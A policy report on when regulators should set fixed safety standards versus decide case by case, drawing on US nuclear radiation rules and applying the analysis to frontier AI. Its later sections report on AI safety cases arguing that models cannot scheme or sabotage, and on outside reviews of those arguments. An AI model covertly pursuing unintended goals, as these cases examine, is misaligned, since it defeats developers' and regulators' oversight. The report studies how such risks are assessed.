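# When to set a fixed safety standard and when to decide case by case

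## What a safety standard is and what it is compared with

Governments that regulate hazardous technologies have two basic ways of deciding how safe is safe enough. They can set a safety standard, which is a general requirement fixed in advance for a whole class of plants or products, such as an emission limit or a test that every new product has to pass. Alternatively, they can decide case by case, weighing the risks and benefits of each plant, product or AI model against the alternatives to it. Nuclear regulators in the United States use both methods for the same hazard, which makes the difference easy to see.

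The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and other uses of radioactive material, caps the radiation dose that workers and the public may receive. The caps apply to every licensee, including hospitals and universities as well as power plants. An inspector checks whether a plant complies by comparing the dose with the limit, regardless of how much electricity the plant supplies or how cheaply its owner could have added shielding.

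The agency decides whether to license the reactor itself case by case. A company that wants to build one submits an application, and the agency reviews that application and the design. Under a final rule from the NRC, the applicant can rely on an authorisation that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to a demonstration reactor of the same design, but the agency still judges the applicant's argument for that particular reactor.

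Regulators could in principle use either method alone. Under dose limits alone, anyone could run any reactor that kept doses under the cap. If officials instead decided every case individually, they would work out a permissible dose for each plant from the people living near it, the cost of protecting them and the value of the power, and two similar plants might end up with quite different limits.

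### Two meanings of "standard"

Lawyers use the word "standard" for nearly the opposite of a fixed safety standard. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) explains their usage with traffic law. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a "rule" because one fact, the driver's speed, settles whether the driver has broken it. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a "standard" because someone has to look at the road conditions afterwards and decide whether the driver was reasonable. In legal vocabulary, then, a safety standard with a number in it is a rule. To keep the two meanings apart, this report calls the lawyers' kind an "open-ended legal standard", meaning a broad duty whose content someone settles only when applying it.

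US radiation law contains both a rule and a standard. The rule is the set of dose limits, and the standard is a duty, about 50 years old, for licensees to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, explains that the limits set the maximum dose and ALARA requires licensees to keep doses as far below it as is practical. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defending the plan: "We're raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety." Nieh was using "standard" in its everyday sense of a level of quality, but the proposal would abolish what lawyers call a standard and keep what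 they call a rule.

ALARA also shows why requirements should not be sorted by how general their wording is. Its wording is general and the same for every licensee, but what it requires of a particular hospital depends on what that hospital can reasonably achieve, which someone has to work out on the spot. In practice, an open-ended legal standard leaves the matter to case-by-case decisions. The NRC makes roughly this complaint in its proposed rule, where it criticizes parts of the present framework for "excessive subjectivity" and describes some of them as open to selective or inconsistent enforcement. The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order that directed the agency to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead.

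Critics think the public would lose protection. *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), a statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the proposal a product of political pressure. The main question is whether reducing doses below the limit prevents harm. Under the linear no-threshold model, the usual assumption in radiation protection, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. If that is right, a plant just under the limit that could cheaply halve its doses is doing avoidable harm, which a limit alone does not prevent. If very low doses are harmless, reducing them further is mostly wasted effort. The NRC now holds that the model may lead to overcautious measures at low doses. Yet it would keep limits that, as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced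 by NRC* (2026) points out, rest on the same model. The proposal therefore looks more like a change in legal form than a new estimate of the hazard, though such a change can still alter how much radiation people receive.

The weakness the critics point to consists of two faults, which lawyers call under-inclusion and over-inclusion. A requirement is under-inclusive when it allows some cases that are not safe enough, and over-inclusive when it forbids some that are safe enough. A 65-mile-an-hour limit is both, because it lets a driver do 60 in thick fog and forbids 75 on a dry, empty road at noon. Any number fixed in advance will have both faults to some degree, since the people who set it could not foresee every case.

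### The range between a number and a judgement

Korobkin treats rules and open-ended legal standards as the two ends of a spectrum and describes how a law can move along it in either direction. Few real requirements are at either end. A rule moves toward the other end when officials make exceptions that people cannot foresee. If courts occasionally excuse a speeding driver who was taking a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit is still a rule, but a less pure one. If they excuse drivers often, and nobody can tell beforehand whom they will excuse, the posted limit no longer determines the outcome. A rule with a long list of clearly stated exceptions is complicated, but it is still a rule because people can foresee the exceptions.

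An open-ended legal standard moves the opposite way, toward a rule, when decision-makers rely on precedent. In Korobkin's example, a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court finds that an apartment without heat fails the test. The law stays as open-ended as before if later courts look at the facts afresh and happen to agree, but it gains a rule about heat if they treat the first decision as settling that no unheated apartment is habitable. Laws that list the factors a judge must consider without giving them weights fall somewhere between rules and standards. People subject to such a law know which facts will count but often cannot tell how the case will come out.

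The NRC's proposal would move some radiation rules towards fixed standards and others towards case-by-case decisions. In part of the agency's guidance on the accidents that a plant's design has to withstand, the tests have included whether the resulting dose is "well within" a limit or only a "small fraction of" it. The proposal would replace those phrases with a single figure of 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose). It would also let workers exceed certain annual limits if their employers take specified steps and the doses stay below a ceiling covering several years. This adds an exception with stated conditions, which makes the rule more complicated. Although the rulemaking is meant to reduce subjectivity, another provision would bring some back by allowing variances from the public dose limits "on a case-by-case basis", given adequate controls. Much would depend on how freely the agency grants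 them.

Safety standards, however precise, also differ in whether they prescribe a result or the means of achieving it. The dose limits are performance standards, which prescribe only the result, so a plant may meet them with thicker walls, shorter shifts or remote handling. Other standards prescribe the means, for instance by requiring a particular device. Either type may apply to everyone or only above a threshold, a measured value at which a requirement takes effect. The NRC's replacement for ALARA would use thresholds, with stricter protective measures as a worker's potential dose approaches the limit.

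### Fischhoff's three conditions

Given the choice, when should a regulator write a safety standard at all? The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, then at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, came to this question from nuclear safety. A report written for the NRC by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, had treated decisions about acceptable risk as an essential step in managing technology. Acceptable risk here means a level of risk that people judge tolerable given the benefits and the alternatives. Four years later Fischhoff (1984), in *Setting Standards*, argued that standards are an effective means of managing hazardous technologies only if three conditions hold:

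1. Setting general standards is preferable to deciding case by case.
2. Somebody can justify, on normative grounds, a general safety philosophy that balances risk against other factors.
3. The people who write the standard translate that philosophy faithfully into operational terms.

Fischhoff wrote that, in practice, regulators rarely develop and enforce standards in an integrated, systematic way, and that the standards often fail to achieve their purpose as a result. He added that a standard's effectiveness is sensitive to drafting details that seem merely technical.

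When the NRC last overhauled its radiation dose limits, in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in industries that involve no radiation. This safety philosophy is definite enough to argue with. It compares radiation workers with other workers and leaves out whether their own employer could protect them better at little cost. *Thoughts on the Establishment of Standards*, a working paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis that uses radiation doses as one of its examples, starts instead from the principle that a standard should depend on the available alternatives and on what the public prefers among their probable consequences. The two principles could lead to different limits. Fischhoff came to doubt that any single level of risk could suit every technology, a view he set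 out in *Acceptable Risk* (1994).

Putting a philosophy into practice involves choices that matter just as much. Radiation comes in several types and reaches different parts of the body, so a limit on dose requires a definition of dose. The 1991 rules used effective dose, which applies correction factors to express any exposure as if the whole body had received it. A regulator also has to decide whose risk counts. *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making* (Kadak, 2008), a lecture for engineering students, gives the example of a reactor safety goal for prompt deaths, those that follow soon after an accident. The goal applies to an average individual living within one mile of the site boundary. The same numerical limit would be stricter if it applied to the most exposed person at the boundary, because a few people can face much more risk than the average.

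Only one of the three conditions, the preference for general standards over case-by-case decisions, settles which method to use. *Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky, 2003) offers a first test, based on how much work each method takes. When similar situations come up often, writing one rule for all of them usually takes less work. When situations are rare and differ a good deal, resolving each as it arises may take less. This fits what the NRC does. The same question about dose comes up repeatedly at plants, hospitals and laboratories, whereas a novel reactor design raises questions that may not recur.

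Whether general standards are preferable depends on the other two conditions as well as on cost. Individual decisions should be compared with a particular standard that sets a particular number. If the plants in a class differ so much in their benefits and alternatives that no single balance of risk and benefit is defensible for all of them, any number will be wrong for many plants, and individual decisions start to look better however cheaply inspectors can enforce the number. If the philosophy is sound but the drafters chose a poor measure of dose, people will still get hurt even though plants comply. Case-by-case decisions should get the same scrutiny. Officials who make them also need some idea of acceptable risk, and if they never write it down, they may use a different one for each plant.

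### What else bears on the choice

Four other considerations affect the comparison, and people sometimes cite them in favour of standards more readily than the evidence warrants. First, a number published in advance should tell companies and the public what to expect, provided the regulator keeps to it. Second, writing a standard can draw on more expertise and public comment than a single licensing decision does, but it also gives industry one large target for capture, meaning control of the decision by the interests it is meant to regulate. Third, standards have symbolic value, because a policymaker can point to a published limit as proof of having acted, whether or not it reduces the hazard. Fourth, a standard may close off choices that have option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, or it may create new choices, as when a technology-forcing standard requires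 more than existing technology can deliver and industry develops what is missing.

Governments in 2026 are deciding which method to use for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. With a fixed standard, they could put the same requirements on every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Deciding case by case, they could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They could also act against individual models, as an order of June 2026 did against two. Bodansky's test doesn't clearly favour either method. New models can have different capabilities from old ones, which favours individual judgement, and Korobkin adds that a rule becomes outdated where the right answer to the same facts changes quickly. But each new model raises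 much the same questions about misuse and loss of control, and an agency that answered them from scratch every time would repeat much of its work.

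## The case for judging each decision on its merits

Bodansky's test compares how much work the two methods take and leaves out how good the resulting decisions are. Case-by-case judgement starts with an advantage in quality, because a standard can only take options away. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney made this argument in 1974 in *Thoughts on the Establishment of Standards*, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

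### Keeney's model

Suppose a company can choose among several designs for a nuclear plant. Design 1 releases at most one unit of radiation a year, design 2 at most two, and so on. Nobody can be sure what a design will lead to, so each design j has a range of possible consequences x, which cover health, the price of electricity and anything else the public cares about. Each consequence has a probability, p(x | j), and a value to society, u(x). Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the design's expected value to society:

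U(j) = Σ p(x | j) × u(x)

The best design for society is the one with the highest U(j). A standard that caps releases at k units outlaws every design above k, so the best design that remains legal has to satisfy

(highest U(j) among designs with j ≤ k) ≤ (highest U(j) among all designs)

Someone who knows the consequences and shares society's goals never decides better with a standard than without one, because the best design under the cap can't be better than the best design overall. If the best design overall is under the cap, the standard makes no difference, but if it is over the cap, society has to settle for one that is worse or, at best, equally good.

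Keeney still saw a use for standards, because the people who build and run plants usually have goals of their own, and a cap can push them towards the design society would have picked. The figures in this table are illustrative and not Keeney's.

| Design, or level of the cap | Value to society | Value to the operator | Society gets, if the operator chooses under this cap | Society gets, if an ideal decider chooses under this cap |
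|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 (same as no cap) | 10 | 80 | 10 | 70 |

With no cap, the operator picks design 5 and society gets 10 out of a possible 70. Under a cap of 2, the operator picks design 2, its favourite among the legal designs, and society gets the full 70. The cap adds 60 only because the operator's goals differ from society's. An ideal decider would have reached 70 without a cap.

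A cap set at the wrong level also harms society. A cap of 1 leaves society with 40, even when an ideal decider makes the choice. Less radiation can be worse for society because very low releases raise costs, and at some point the extra safety isn't worth the more expensive electricity. Keeney imagined a group of environmentalists who cared more about releases than society as a whole did, and showed that they would choose too clean a design if they had the power. Each side would also lobby for a cap that suited it. The differences in goals that justify a standard can therefore also arise among the people who write it.

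All this supports case-by-case decisions less than it first appears to, because the result assumes a decider with both the right goals and the right information, and few real deciders have both. An official who reviews each plant may well have goals closer to society's than the operator's are, but could still misjudge the consequences. If the official mistook design 4 for the best, society would be left with 30. A cap of 3 would have prevented that mistake.

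### One cap for different plants

Keeney's model covers a single decision, whereas a standard covers many. *Standards for Facility Siting* (Baecher, 1975), another working paper from his institute, addresses this difference. At the best level of emissions for a site, the rate at which society would trade emissions against other impacts equals the rate at which engineers can actually trade them. That level depends on local facts such as population density and the weather that disperses a plant's emissions, so a uniform standard can only approximate the best level for any particular site.

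Suppose the operator in the illustrative example has a second plant in a remote valley with few neighbours, where designs 1 to 5 are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 70 to society. A regulator who judged each plant correctly would cap the first at 2 and the second at 4, for a total of 70 + 80 = 150. If both plants must have the same cap, the best choice is 3, which yields 60 + 60 = 120, a loss of 30. That cap is too loose for the first plant (under-inclusive) and too strict for the second (over-inclusive).

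To gain the extra 30, however, the regulator has to tell the two plants apart. A regulator who mixed them up would cap the first at 4 and the second at 2, for a total of 70, which is worse than the uniform cap and even worse than the 80 from having no caps at all. If the regulator either gets both plants right or mixes them up, individual judgement beats the uniform cap only when the regulator is right more than five times in eight. A regulator without enough expertise might not be right that often, and this calculation leaves out the cost of the reviews.

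Keeney saw how one general requirement could produce different answers for different plants. Instead of capping releases, the government could set how much the price of electricity may rise to avoid one more unit of radiation exposure. Each builder would then have to choose the best design at that rate. A crowded site and a remote one could have different releases even though the same values governed both. If the government set the rate wrongly, the designs would shift towards what operators or environmentalists preferred. Someone would also have to check each builder's estimates of cost and exposure, which would bring back much of the work of case-by-case review.

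Nobody knows society's values exactly. Baecher thought regulators should treat this like any other uncertainty, by averaging over the values society might plausibly hold and paying for research where it would most improve the decision. He also wanted regulators to ask people about effects they understand, such as illness, even though a workable standard has to limit something measurable, such as radiation at a plant's boundary. Both pieces of advice apply as much to an official deciding a single case as to one drafting a standard.

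### Why no single level of risk suits every technology

Baecher also concluded that regulators can't simply carry an acceptable level of some impact over from one technology to another. Fischhoff made this the central point of his 1994 article. He could see why people want one acceptable level of risk. A single level would give designers a clear target, and regulators could settle the questions of value once and leave their technical staff to check compliance.

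Fischhoff objected that people don't accept risks in isolation. They accept courses of action, some of whose consequences are risks. A driver may take a bigger risk to pass a slow car, but put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed if waiting is little trouble. The risk the driver finds acceptable depends on the benefit and the alternatives, and Fischhoff thought no reasonable person would want a fixed level to govern their own life. A court ruling on vinyl chloride had led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to survey the risk levels that regulators accepted, and the agency could identify no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff wrote that it would have been a serious indictment of the agencies if they had all demanded the same level from very different technologies.

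Acceptability also depends on who bears the risk. Some regulations limit the risk to a person who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years, for instance to a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. Fischhoff compared two people such a limit treats alike: a middle-aged worker who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute, and a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived. In his view, cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve this, because it can approve a technology if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

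Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable if it creates an acceptable balance of risks and benefits for every member of society. Taken literally, this test would give everyone a veto, and well-informed people could use theirs to demand far more than fair compensation. He therefore proposed a softer version, in which panels of ordinary citizens, with time to think and help from interviewers, would work out which trade-offs people with reasonable attitudes to risk would accept. Analysts would then estimate how a given technology affects different people and compare the results with those trade-offs.

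His alternative to a fixed level of risk is thus also a general rule, about trade-offs, which analysts apply to one technology at a time. It would be hard to apply, as he admitted, because the estimates it needs are often uncertain by orders of magnitude. His argument is strongest against a single level of risk for reactors, pesticides and cars together, and weaker against one for a class of similar reactors, whose benefits and neighbours may differ only a little.

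The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Problems with Rules* (1995), collected objections that apply even within a single class, including over-inclusion, under-inclusion and evasion. A rule with clear edges shows people exactly how far they can go, so they can do something technically legal that causes much the same harm. If an AI law covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer could stop training just below the threshold and make up the missing capability in some other way. An official who judged the model itself would not need to consider the threshold. Sunstein still thought the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions depended on context. Developers can also game case-by-case decisions by learning which arguments officials find persuasive.

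### Safety cases for frontier AI

The main proposal for judging frontier models individually is the safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally adopted the method in 1965. It spread to other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules made companies think hard about safety. In several of these industries, a company can't get a licence to build or operate until the regulator has approved its safety case.

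*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the method would work for AI. A safety case has to state an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. It also needs an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for each step, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. For the models of 2024, the natural argument was inability, meaning that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. More capable models will need other arguments, for instance that safeguards would stop them, and Buhl and colleagues thought the methods for supporting those were much less mature.

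They didn't claim that safety cases are always better than precise rules. They listed six conditions that favour them:

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases over precise rules |
|---|---|
| Experts have little confidence about which precise actions reduce risk enough | Rules could lock in practices that are inadequate or unnecessary, and developers need a reason to invent better ones |
| Changing a rule is slow and difficult | Rules are more likely to go out of date and hold back safer practice |
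| Developers know much more than the regulator | Making developers identify adequate practices is more efficient |
| The activity poses a high risk | A higher cost of compliance is more likely to be worth imposing |
| The requirement covers few developers and systems | Few companies bear the cost, enforcement is cheaper, and reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough |
| The developers can absorb the cost and the legal uncertainty | A higher cost of compliance is more likely to be worth imposing |

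Buhl and colleagues concluded that frontier AI fits this list well. They thought rules would probably be hard to specify, because the systems are new, change fast, serve many purposes and lack standard designs, and because nobody understands their inner workings in detail. Developers probably know more than regulators, although several governments had set up AI safety institutes to catch up, and some of what developers know is hard to pass on even when disclosure is required. Frontier development takes so much computing power, money and skill that only a handful of fairly rich companies would be covered, though Buhl and colleagues weren't sure the number would stay small. They called high risk only "possible" because experts disagree, but found it hard to rule out for future systems. The speed of change also makes outdated rules a bigger worry, because a limit on AI models that stayed in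 force as long as the NRC's 1991 dose limits would become useless well before that period ended.

Half of these conditions (high risk, few developers and wealthy ones) are reasons society might be willing to pay for individual review, but they don't show that the reviewers will decide well. The developers' greater knowledge also counts against individual review, since a regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to spot a bad argument. Buhl and colleagues conceded part of this, warning that regulators who never have to specify safe practice may develop less expertise of their own. They also left open whether a company determined to evade the regulator would find rules or safety cases easier to game. In other industries, they reported, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

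### What reviewers have found

Outsiders have been able to examine real safety cases since 2025. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

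Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly but found serious gaps in it. They cited two accidents as evidence against the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, people who had access to a sensitive system and were hiding nothing caused severe harm because the ordinary checks failed. A model with similar access might also be able to cause severe harm without stealth.

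The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They also couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research. A regulator could have sent the document back on these grounds. This counts in favour of the method, because DeepMind had stated its assumptions where others could challenge them. Requiring only a pass mark on the same tests would have left the assumption about stealth hidden.

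The review shows how much labour this takes. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, on one round of comments on one argument about one kind of risk. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluations and governance. They spent part of that time supplying things DeepMind hadn't provided, such as an analysis of how the model might cause harm. They thought that with closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing parts. A regulator with legal powers could presumably do that, but it would still have to find people with the right expertise, and companies in a hurry to release models would press it to be quick.

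Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes risk reports that closely resemble safety cases and has outsiders review them. In the first, a 2025 pilot, the company argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later model, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. By August 2026 the format had become elaborate. In the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers didn't intend, Anthropic defends eight numbered claims, two of them divided into sub-claims. They include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and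 that its own list of threats is good enough.

The value of the outside reviews depends on what the reviewers can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. In October 2026 the company began giving a METR team roughly the access an employee would have. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and to be independent of the company they assess.

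The new access produced a more pointed review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Deciding whether a model had passed this threshold took expert judgement and a great deal of internal data. Other experts can't check much of that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, although the evaluators were free to publish their broad conclusions about risk.

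Companies that build products on frontier models have even less information to base safety decisions on. A hospital arguing that its own AI system is safe would need to include the developer's argument about the underlying model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that frontier developers don't currently make such arguments available.

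### Judging a model once

A review of one model on its merits can still miss what happens to the model later. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this objection to approval before release in an opinion piece, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He argued that to certify a model in advance, a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task users might set it, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. Some of those tools won't exist yet when the model is certified. He wanted independent assessors to watch how systems behave in use, with obligations that grow with a system's impact and autonomy.

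Stoica co-founded several technology companies, including Databricks, and has an interest in light rules before release. His comparison with people also supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Society doesn't lock up everyone capable of crime, but it requires drivers and doctors to qualify before they start, and he accepts testing in advance as a baseline. Watching for harm works best when the first harms are small enough to learn from, and the first harm from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could be too large for that. He is right, though, that a certificate goes out of date, and this applies as much to a safety case as to a fixed test if nobody reviews them again.

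Feakins and colleagues made a related criticism based on safety engineering, where a safety case is supposed to follow a system from its first design until its retirement. Most work on AI safety cases has concentrated on deployment, when the developer argues that the finished model is safe because tests found nothing too alarming. By contrast, engineers call an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues feared that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that confirm what a company has already decided to do.

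The method allows for changes after release. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer plans in advance for a year of improvement from better prompting and added software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. A newly discovered way round the model's safeguards could also trigger an update. This largely answers Stoica's objection, but it makes the shortage of expertise worse. If one round of review takes four person-months and a model changes several times a year, a regulator will need a standing team for each developer. Most people qualified to join such a team already work for the companies they would be reviewing.

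## The case for fixed standards

A regulator that needs a standing team for every developer has good reason to look for questions it can answer once. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, analyses when that is worthwhile. Lawmakers can decide what a law requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, or they can pass an open-ended legal standard and leave a court or agency to decide later what it requires. A fixed limit takes more work to write, because somebody has to do the research even for situations that may never arise. An open-ended legal standard takes more work to apply, because officials have to do similar research for every case, and so do people who want to know beforehand whether they may act.

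Which method takes less effort depends mainly on how often similar cases come up, as in Bodansky's test. Kaplow counted everyone whose conduct the law governs, not only those who end up before an official. Millions of drivers choose a speed every day. A posted limit saves all of them some effort, so setting it can be worth careful study even if very few of them go to court.

### The break-even number of cases

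A short formula captures the argument. Suppose a standard costs F to write. Judging one case individually costs c, and applying the standard to one case costs s, where both figures include what companies spend as well as what officials spend. The standard will fit some cases badly, so let L be the average extra loss per case from its poor fit, compared with individual decisions. Over n cases, individual judgement costs nc and the standard costs F + n(s + L). The standard is cheaper when

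F + n(s + L) < nc

which rearranges to

n > F / (c − s − L)

as long as c − s − L is positive. If L is at least as large as c − s, the standard loses as much on each case as it saves, or more, and no number of cases will pay back the cost of writing it.

As an illustration, let the standard cost $1,000,000 to write and $1,000 to apply, and let an individual decision cost $50,000.

| Average loss from poor fit (L) | Cases needed before the standard pays |
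|---|---|
| −$51,000 | 11 |
| $0 | 21 |
| $20,000 | 35 |
| $40,000 | 112 |
| $49,000 or more | It never pays |

Real officials may misjudge cases badly enough that a crude standard gives better results on average, which would make L negative. The first row covers this possibility. L can't be negative for Keeney's ideal decider, who never does worse than a standard.

By the same formula, a standard can lose money when technology changes quickly. If the standard serves only 20 cases before it goes out of date, then even if it fits every case perfectly, it saves at most 20 × $49,000 = $980,000, which is less than it cost to write.

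### Knowing the test in advance

Fixed standards are cheaper to administer, and they also help companies plan. A company that knows the test beforehand can design its product to pass, or drop the project before spending much on it. Shielding, for example, is easier to add to a reactor during design than after construction. An AI developer that knew which safeguards it would have to demonstrate could likewise budget for them before starting an expensive training run.

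*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) explains how a safety standard can encourage investment by protecting companies from unpredictable lawsuits. In its model, some plant designs are safe without precautions, and others are safe only if the owner takes them. After an accident, a court can see whether the owner took precautions, but it sometimes misjudges whether the design needed them.

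Suppose, with illustrative figures, that precautions cost $30 million. An unsafe plant without them has a 10% chance of an accident, a safe plant has a 5% chance, and courts misjudge the design a quarter of the time. The damages have to be high enough that the owner of an unsafe plant would rather pay for precautions:

0.10 × 0.75 × damages = $30 million, so damages = $400 million

The owner of a safe plant, who rightly skips the precautions, then faces an expected bill of 0.05 × 0.25 × $400 million = $5 million. If the plant would earn its owner only $4 million, nobody will build it, however much the public would gain from the electricity. If a regulator examined the design beforehand and found it safe, and that finding limited the owner's liability, the plant could still be built.

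This works only if companies capture less than the full social value of what they do, courts make enough mistakes to deter safe companies, and the regulator has some expertise. Schwartzstein and Shleifer found that if regulators make the same errors as courts, regulation alone does no better than lawsuits alone and may do worse. They also thought that compliance usually shouldn't end a company's liability. If regulators sometimes pass unsafe designs, full immunity makes sense only for activities worth having even when careless companies carry them out. They thought some vaccines might qualify, but not aircraft maintenance. For other activities, compliance should reduce the damages without removing them.

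The model supports early decisions more clearly than it supports general standards. In the model, the regulator classifies each company or design before the company goes ahead, and a licence for one particular reactor could give the same protection. A general standard also lets the company know the test before it has a design to submit.

Events in June 2026 made this argument more pressing for AI companies. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in its briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented and warned of uncertainty for the AI and cloud-computing industry. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. It objected that the government had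 acted over "a narrow potential jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and that applying the same test to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The department revoked the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

Other companies and legislators want more certainty too. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach" in place of an undefined federal process. Representative Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

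Developers would prefer a test they can be sure of passing, so their support is weak evidence that a standard would protect the public. Not everyone who dislikes improvised decisions wants fixed standards. The think tank Third Way also criticised the June order as ad hoc, but it wants the government to vet every frontier model before release. Anthropic asked for a process set by statute, which could still involve judging each model individually.

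### Treating like cases alike

A published standard also lets companies and the public check whether the government is being fair. In the same month as the order against Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Differences between the models may have justified giving Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI only a request, but outsiders had no published test for judging this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not disclosed the order against Anthropic.

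The same openness matters for questions of value, such as what risk is acceptable. Officials who write a standard can answer that question once, in a document that everyone can read and dispute, as the NRC did when it compared radiation workers with workers in other industries. If they judge each case separately, they may never write their answer down. Publication doesn't guarantee a real debate, though, because a drafter can settle much of the question by choosing what to measure, and few members of the public will notice.

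A general rule may also reduce the influence of lobbying. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) models a rule-maker that depends on companies for information and believes what they tell it. In the model, care in any one activity benefits everybody a little, while the company that carries out the activity pays the whole cost.

Suppose there are 100 such companies. One more unit of care by any of them costs that company 60 cents and is worth $1 to the group, or 1 cent to each company, so the group gains 40 cents. If each company has its own rule, a company that accepts one more unit of care loses 59 cents, so it lobbies for less. The others would each gain only a cent from the extra care, so they don't bother to argue. If one rule covers all 100, a company that supports one more unit of care for everyone pays 60 cents and receives 100 × 1 cent = $1. It gains 40 cents,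 so it lobbies for more care.

A single rule achieves this but fits some companies poorly. A company whose care costs $1.50 a unit has to follow the same rule, although society would be better off if the company took less care. Mahoney and Sanchirico concluded that the choice depends on the average cost across activities and how widely the costs vary. They also assumed that the rule-maker can commit in advance to a single rule. If companies can obtain exceptions afterwards, each will go back to lobbying for its own.

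### Deciding before the pressure starts

Agreeing on a test before a developer trains a model has value of its own. Nobody knows yet whether the model will fail, so officials and the developer have less at stake in the result. Once the model exists, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, customers may be waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Every reason for an exception then looks more convincing, to officials as well as to the developer.

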